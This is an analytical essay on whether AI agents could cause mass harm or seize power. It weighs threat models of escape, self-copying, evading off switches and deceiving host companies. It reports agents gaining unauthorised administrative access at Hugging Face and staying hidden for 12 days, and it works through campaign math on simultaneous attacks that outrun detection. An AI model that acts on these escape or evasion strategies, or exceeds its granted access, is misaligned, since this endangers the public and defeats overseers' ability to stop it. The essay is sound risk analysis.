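The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that RAND had given no reason why a future AI should limit itself to three methods that humans had already thought of. It also argued that a conqueror doesn't need to kill everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's 9 million. An AI that gained control that way could bring about extinction later, at any speed.

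Rotterdam is a poor example for an AI with no body. The Dutch faced an army that was already in their country and could bomb another city the next day, and the British didn't surrender after air raids that killed far more people. An agent would have to show that it could keep hurting people, and whether it could is in dispute. But the objection is right that RAND's threshold was extremely high. At the Rotterdam ratio, subduing the whole world would take about a million deaths. RAND's conclusion that an AI probably couldn't cause extinction with nuclear weapons is compatible with billions of deaths, so anyone who cites the study to show that AI couldn't cause mass casualties is misusing it.

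### How much intelligence can replace experiment

Much of this dispute is about testable facts. Utilities can practise running their systems by hand. Researchers can measure whether filters and lamps reduce infections, and whether an AI's advice makes beginners competent in a laboratory. They can also test whether an agent can copy itself and keep the copies running in a sealed test network. The results would show how much of each scenario already works and how much protection exists, though they wouldn't settle what a superintelligence could do.

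The harder disagreement is about how many trials a very capable planner would need. *Contra EY*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, asks whether an AI could destroy humanity without any trial and error. People normally have to fail many times before they can build something new, and an AI that had to fail repeatedly in the physical world would give people many chances to notice it.

Yudkowsky's answer is that things much smarter than humans would learn from much less evidence. He accepts that there is a limit, because one bit of information, the answer to an ideal yes-or-no question, can rule out at most half of the possibilities by probability. Suppose that exactly one of *N* equally likely designs works. Identifying it then takes at least

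bits of information needed = log₂ N

For a million designs, that is about 20 bits. Someone who tested the designs one at a time would need about half a million trials on average, while a perfect planner whose every test ruled out half of the remaining designs would need 20. So intelligence could greatly reduce the number of experiments, but it can't eliminate them unless the missing information is already in data somebody else has collected. If each test took a week and depended on the result of the last, even the perfect planner would need 20 weeks. Real tests are also noisy, and often nobody can design one that rules out half of the possibilities.

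An older claim by Yudkowsky, which a reader of the newsletter Understanding AI quotes and disputes, shows where the argument overreaches. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". Even if that is true, it couldn't tell from three frames whether the theory was right, because other theories predict the same fall. An AI that had to succeed at the first attempt would need to know which theory was right.

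Yudkowsky also points out that critics once doubted that even a superintelligence could predict the shapes of proteins, until the AI system AlphaFold 2 did it. The critics were wrong, but AlphaFold learned from a huge number of structures that scientists had measured in experiments over decades. *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty* objects that such successes come from areas with plenty of data and a clear goal, and may not carry over to scientific discovery, which often has neither. This objection is strongest for designs unlike anything that exists, because nobody has collected data on them, and weaker where an AI could build on a large published literature.

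Robots and automated laboratories could reduce an AI's need for people to do physical work, but it would still have to run tests. An article in Understanding AI argued that few if any robots could repair power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers, so an AI that killed off humanity would soon lose its electricity. A reader replied that this would soon change. In June 2025 RAND warned that if highly capable AI were combined with agile robots, a hostile AI might be able to take control of millions of them through a software update.

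If that happened, remote access would let an attacker do much more than it does now, since anyone who took over the robots could act physically wherever the robots were. People can measure and regulate how many such machines there are, what they can do and who can update their software. *AI 2027* puts its attack after the robots arrive, so it largely agrees with the sceptics that an AI would need a way to act physically, but it disagrees with them about how soon people will build one.

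## How a remote AI differs from a remote human

Until people build millions of capable robots, an AI agent has to work like a criminal operating from abroad, by sending commands and messages. The argument from human attackers relies on this similarity, but AI agents and human attackers also differ in important ways.

A lot depends on whether people are directing the agent. A criminal can provide it with a bank account, a name and a contact who launders money. An agent acting alone, against its developer's wishes, would have to find substitutes for all of these.

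| | Human attacker | AI agent directed by people | AI agent acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | From a student's to a state team's | Strong at break-ins; operators can add knowledge of the target | Strong at break-ins, weaker on unusual systems |
| Speed | Days to months | Hours, plus any wait for approval | Hours |
| Number | One person or a team | As many copies as the operators can pay for | As many copies as it can find computers for |
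| Cost | Wages or a share of the proceeds | Roughly $11 an hour per copy | The same, but it has to find the money |
| Patience | Limited by boredom and deadlines | Tireless while the operators keep it running | Tireless until somebody stops it |
| Reliability | Makes mistakes | Sometimes makes up results, which people can check | Sometimes makes up results, and nobody checks |
| Money | Accounts, cash, known launderers | The operators' | Donations, earnings or theft, often hard to spend |
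| Legal identity | Their own or a stolen one | The operators' | None |
| Trusted accomplices | Friends, a gang or a government | The operators | Its own copies, and strangers online |
| Fear of punishment | Some, unless a state protects them | The operators' | No prison, but its developer can retrain or withdraw it |
| Dependence on computers that others can switch off | Slight, since a new laptop is cheap | High with a hosted model, lower on the operators' own machines | Total |

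An AI agent matches or beats most human attackers on speed, cost, patience and how many can work at once, and in tests it is now excellent at breaking into systems. It is worse than they are at almost everything that requires another person's trust or permission. Its patience is also less proven over long periods. Agents have kept going through thousands of failures over several days, but no public case shows one staying hidden in a network for more than a year, as Russia's hackers did in Ukraine.

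### Speed, scale, scope and sophistication

In *Where AI Provides Value*, published on Schneier on Security in June 2025, Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that speed, scale, scope and sophistication can each make AI worth using even when a person would do the job better. Speed matters when people can do a task but are too slow for the result to be useful. Scale means doing in millions of places at once what a person does well in one. Scope means handling more kinds of task than any one person could, even if a specialist would be better at each. Sophistication means taking account of more factors than a person can keep track of, as the best chess programs do.

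Four months later, Schneier and the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron applied the same list to hacking. In Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, they argued that an agent needs to excel at only one of the four to be useful to an attacker. Part of their evidence was a contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seven teams found 54 new vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time. They also predicted that agents might look for vulnerabilities during an attack instead of months beforehand. They expected the most skilled humans to keep an advantage for a while, but that advantage has since shrunk a great deal, at least for break-ins.

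Breadth of knowledge may be a more important difference between an agent and a lone human than speed. Lindsay argued that sabotage takes a large organisation, mostly because no single person knows networks, turbines, the local language and how to move money. A single model has some knowledge of all of these. It may be worse at each than the specialist a government would hire, but it can work without recruiting that specialist or relying on them to keep quiet.

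These advantages trade off against each other. Schneier on Security points out that with a fixed amount of computing power, an attacker generally has to choose between scale and sophistication, either running many copies or letting a few think for longer. A wider scope often reduces accuracy too, because models can do badly on tasks that are truly new.

The list also implies that AI would add little to tasks that aren't held up by a lack of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. North Korea could launder the Bybit money because it had spent years building relationships with brokers, and thinking faster wouldn't have earned their trust.

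### Several hundred million copies

A human hacker can't make a second hacker by copying a file. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumed that this AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power that went into the training would then be enough for

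10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

That is about 300 million years of running one copy, or one year of running 300 million copies. Karnofsky compares this number of copies to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and expects them to earn money to buy more hardware.

His assumptions come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, adjusted for an early arrival. The number of copies depends on the ratio of the computing power used for training to the computing power needed to run each copy, so it falls if training takes less or each copy needs more. If training took 10²⁷ operations and the computing power per copy stayed the same, there would be 300,000 copies. The computing power needed to run each copy matters more with recent agents, because much of their skill at long tasks comes from processing tens of millions of tokens.

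Nobody could run 300 million copies of a leading model today. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs at best about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Karnofsky's training run would therefore need around 32 million H100s for a year, and no company is known to have that much computing power.

Current prices point the same way. On AISI's hardened test network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost about $11 an hour. Running one copy around the clock for a year would cost about $96,000, so 300 million copies would cost about $29 trillion, which is close to the annual output of the US economy. (These are a customer's prices, and the company that owns the model would pay less.)

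Running far fewer copies is already affordable. At the same rate, the $22 million ransom from the Change Healthcare attack would pay for about 230 copies for a year, and the $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit would pay for almost 16,000. OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working on a single test in July 2026.

Karnofsky's estimate therefore describes a possible future, not what an escaped agent could do now. But even a few hundred copies of an agent would outnumber most hacking groups, and they would work around the clock.

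### What many attempts achieve

Having many copies lets an attacker succeed with a method that usually fails. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

expected number of successes = n × p

Suppose a human team attacks 20 organisations and has a 5% chance of getting into each. On average it gets into one, and it has a 64% chance of getting into at least one. An AI with a tenth of the team's success rate, 0.5%, that made 2,000 attempts would succeed ten times on average, and the chance that every attempt failed would be less than one in 20,000. If each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's network did, the campaign would cost $336,000, or about $34,000 per success.

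The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but attempts by copies of one model generally aren't, because the copies have the same knowledge and blind spots and tend to try the same things. Suppose they all rely on one method, and there is a 90% chance that defenders everywhere have already blocked it. Every attempt fails if the method is blocked, and each has a 5% chance of success if it isn't. The overall chance for any single attempt is still 0.5% and the expected number of successes is still ten, but there is now a 90% chance of no successes and a 10% chance of about a hundred.

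Shared weaknesses therefore make most campaigns fail completely and a few succeed on a huge scale. This is reassuring about the typical campaign but much less so about the worst one.

A single detection can also expose every copy. Suppose the copies attack one after another, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting someone who can stop them all, such as the company that hosts the model. On average, the campaign ends after about 100 attempts. The expected number of successes falls from ten to about 0.5, and the chance of even one success is about a third. Catching one member of a human gang can expose the others too, but it doesn't instantly stop them. In the attack on Hugging Face, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment.

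An attacker can avoid most of this loss by making all the attempts at once, because a warning after the last attempt comes too late. Having many copies and acting fast therefore help much more together than either does alone. But copies that attack at the same time can't learn from each other's failures, and OpenAI's agents depended heavily on sharing what they found.

### What people supply

People who direct an agent can give it expertise as well as money and accounts. Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos reveals about the future of cybersecurity* argues that models like Mythos are strongest on widely used open-source software, which they have seen the most of, and weakest on custom-built, old and industrial systems. It cites a warning from David Lie and Schneier that a model might still succeed against those systems if its user has the expertise it lacks. A former water company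 engineer, for example, might have that expertise. Tests of an AI working alone would miss this danger.

Human operators also make agents more reliable. When Claude made up credentials in the 2025 espionage campaign, its operators could check them and move on. If an agent working alone doesn't catch such an error, it may build the rest of its plan on it. But operators slow an agent down if they insist on approving its steps, and their own fear of arrest may hold them back.

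The lack of a legal identity would hinder an AI agent acting alone but probably wouldn't stop it. The agent can't legally own a building or open a bank account in its own name. Karnofsky notes that it could rent servers by posing as a customer, since nobody has to turn up in person. If a service requires a face or an identity document, the North Korean cases suggest that someone would supply one for a fee.

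An AI agent's most dependable accomplices may be copies of itself. Most of OpenAI's cooperating agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, while the saboteurs Russia hired online often botched the job. But copies can't do physical tasks such as collecting a parcel, and they all need computers to run on.

Sceptics see those computers as the decisive weakness. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis wrote that a safe off switch is "very easily done", because people build the machines. They could hide a device inside that, on a signal, cuts the power or sets off a small grenade.

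Karnofsky agrees that the ability to unplug servers would hinder hostile AIs, but he doesn't find this very reassuring. He thinks a large population of them would find somewhere safe, either with help from human allies or by deceiving the company that ran them. For example, they could exploit flaws in the company's systems to appear to be earning it money while working for themselves. He argues that even if people kept human-level AI rare, a single one could hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself and grow from there.

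The Hugging Face intrusion supports part of each view. Davis's switch would have made no difference, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agents were doing. But the agents had not set themselves up on computers beyond OpenAI's reach, and hiding a fleet of copies for months would be much harder than going unnoticed for 12 days. A human attacker can replace a laptop that stops working, but an agent stops running when its computer does, unless a copy is running somewhere else.

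### Whether the human record understates the danger

Most skilled attackers have never tried to do as much harm as they could. Schneier argued in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021) that even sociopaths don't pursue their interests without limit, because they worry about reputation and punishment and have limited time. He wrote that AI systems won't have the same constraints. If so, the harm hackers have done so far reflects what they wanted to do as well as what they were able to do, and an AI with the same access might do far worse.

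A lack of motive doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to causing serious harm remotely, because states have already tried. Russia's hackers had years of practice, but the blackouts attributed to them ended within a day, even during a war.

Both sides tend not to distinguish fearing punishment from wanting to do harm. Many past attackers had little to fear. Russian officers and North Korean hackers live where they are unlikely to be arrested, and Kivimäki's earlier conviction didn't deter him. Removing the fear of prison therefore changes less than Schneier suggests.

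Attackers who want as much harm as possible are much rarer. Russia isn't a clear example even in Ukraine, since its hackers seem to have held back and its army could use missiles instead. Sandworm's attempt to disable the grid's protective relays comes closest. It failed, but one failure is weak evidence of how often such attacks would fail. Even if they worked 70% of the time, the first would have a 30% chance of failing. Aum Shinrikyo wanted mass deaths, but it didn't attack remotely.

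The record of human attacks probably understates what a skilled attacker who wanted to cause serious harm could do, though there is no good way to estimate by how much. It is more reliable as evidence about recovery, because operators can restore power by closing breakers by hand whatever the attackers intended.

Training may also restrain AI agents. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack, and those that gave destructive commands asked only for a simulation. This is a reason to doubt that an agent acting alone would immediately try to cause as much harm as possible. Such restraints offer less protection against people who want to cause harm, because they can look for a model without them.

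### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and some experts have long hoped that AI would help defenders more. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), Schneier thought that AI might upend attackers' long-standing advantage on the internet. By 2025 he and his co-authors warned that AI might tip the balance completely towards attackers, but also described how defenders could catch up. Developers would use AI to look for vulnerabilities before releasing their software. Later, organisations might use it to find and repair flaws in the programs they run without waiting for the maker, though it isn't clear who would be liable if such a repair broke something.

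The best test so far is Project Glasswing. Since April 2026, Anthropic has given selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos models so they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and publishes the totals (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by Claude models | 37,966 |
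| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by the maintainers | 629 |

Finding flaws is now easier than getting them fixed. Maintainers had fixed about 12% of the flaws reported to them, and fewer than 2% of all the flaws the models had found. Many of the reports were recent, so the share should rise. But Anthropic says the bottleneck is people's capacity to check and report flaws and to write and release fixes.

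VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. The company counted only 217 fixes, and just 15 new ones in two months when Anthropic added almost 12,000 findings. It also traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and found that attackers had exploited two of them.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two counts of fixes differ because 217 covers flaws marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 covers every flaw for which the maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Neither company is a neutral judge, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, and Anthropic sells the model. Both counts leave out some of the benefit to defenders because they exclude flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and quietly fix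 in their own products.

VulnCheck makes a stronger argument about the burden on maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic's scanner produced 34 published reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. Defenders have to read every false report, whereas an attacker can try an exploit and drop it if it fails.

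A released fix protects only those who install it. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 serious vulnerabilities that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Each disclosure adds work for every organisation that runs the software, and these organisations were already falling behind. CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's annual data breach study, which found that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than the year before, and that the average time to fully resolve one rose from 32 days to 43. Together, these increases roughly doubled a typical organisation's exposure, measured as vulnerabilities multiplied by days.

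In the same study, exploiting vulnerabilities overtook using stolen credentials as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in its almost 20-year history. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attributed this more to organisations' growing inability to keep up with fixes than to attackers' use of AI, though they expected new models to make the problem worse.

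Attackers have become much faster. In 2018, the first attack came an average of 63 days after the release of a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. In 2025, it came an average of about seven days before the fix, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) attributes to attackers routinely exploiting vulnerabilities before a fix exists. Installing fixes sooner can't stop those early attacks, but it still helps against later ones. In 2025, at least two groups exploited flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the fixes came out, and three more did so afterwards.

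For now, AI seems to help attackers more than defenders, because it speeds up finding flaws the most and installing fixes the least. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, expects that improvements at the best-defended companies won't reach everyone else, whose software will stay unpatched for years. He hopes the next generation of AI defences will create a new balance. That could well happen for large technology companies while clinics and small water utilities become less safe, and a break-in at a clinic is more likely to hurt someone than one at a technology company.

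The best evidence on the other side is that attackers seem to have reached very few of the flaws Claude found before defenders did. The count is two out of 442, though it includes only published flaws that attackers have been caught using.

### Whether intelligence brings power

Davis's more basic objection to Bostrom, apart from the off switch, was that greater intelligence might not give an AI control over humans. Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence would be to humans as humans are to mice. Davis asked whether it might instead be like an elephant to a mouse, since elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't control what mice do. He also gave little weight to greater speed, because "all that running faster does is to save you time".

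In a reply titled *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that saving time is exactly the kind of ability to worry about. A mind that worked a million times faster than a human's could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. It wouldn't have to be all-powerful to have a decisive advantage over humans, just as humans have one over chimpanzees without being able to do everything. MIRI concedes that if a discovery required a huge particle accelerator, building it might take longer than the thinking.

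That concession covers a lot of what a remote attacker does. If a share *f* of a project is thinking and the rest is waiting for people or machines, then even infinitely fast thinking can speed it up by a factor of only

1 / (1 − f)

By Maschmeyer's count, the attackers spent 14 of the 19 months before Ukraine's first blackout learning to operate the control systems. An AI that learned all of it instantly would still have needed the other five months, making it about four times as fast, which is a serious advantage. It could probably have shortened those five months too, except for the time spent waiting for an employee to open an email.

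In *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader pointed out that people 20,000 years ago had roughly our intelligence but almost none of our power, which came later from writing, tools and accumulated knowledge. Another replied that even those people had spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. The first point is a good reason not to equate intelligence with power, but it applies less to AI models, because they learn from humanity's accumulated writing and can use its software tools from the start.

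Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the sceptical view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), they compare AI to electricity and reject treating it as "akin to a separate species". Velikov, in *AI as Normal Technology*, summarises their view that human power comes from using tools and not from raw intelligence, so capability and power are different. They would control AI partly by limiting its power, for example by monitoring it and giving each system only the access it needs. In a podcast described by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor adds that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices.

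*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that capable systems can be unreliable and that organisations adopt them slowly. It objects that AI might still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Even if that is true, it is little evidence about whether a single agent could take power that nobody gave it.

Some agents have done so on a small scale. OpenAI's agents got administrative access at Hugging Face because they were good at hacking, although nobody had chosen to give it to them. Skill at hacking therefore gives an agent power over computers fairly directly, and limiting its access works only if it can't get around the limits. Kapoor's point is much stronger for power over people and institutions. It is also stronger for an agent acting alone, because an agent working for a government or a company can use the position its operators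 already have.

The power that comes from wealth depends on banks, courts and exchanges continuing to honour it, and they can stop. In the same discussion of Bostrom's book, one reader worried about an AI that traded so well that it came to own a large share of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would sooner close the stock markets permanently and make people buy shares in person, on paper. That is probably too confident, since a careful AI could spread its wealth among many owners. But it would still need these institutions to cooperate, unlike an attacker who only wants to lock a hospital's computers.
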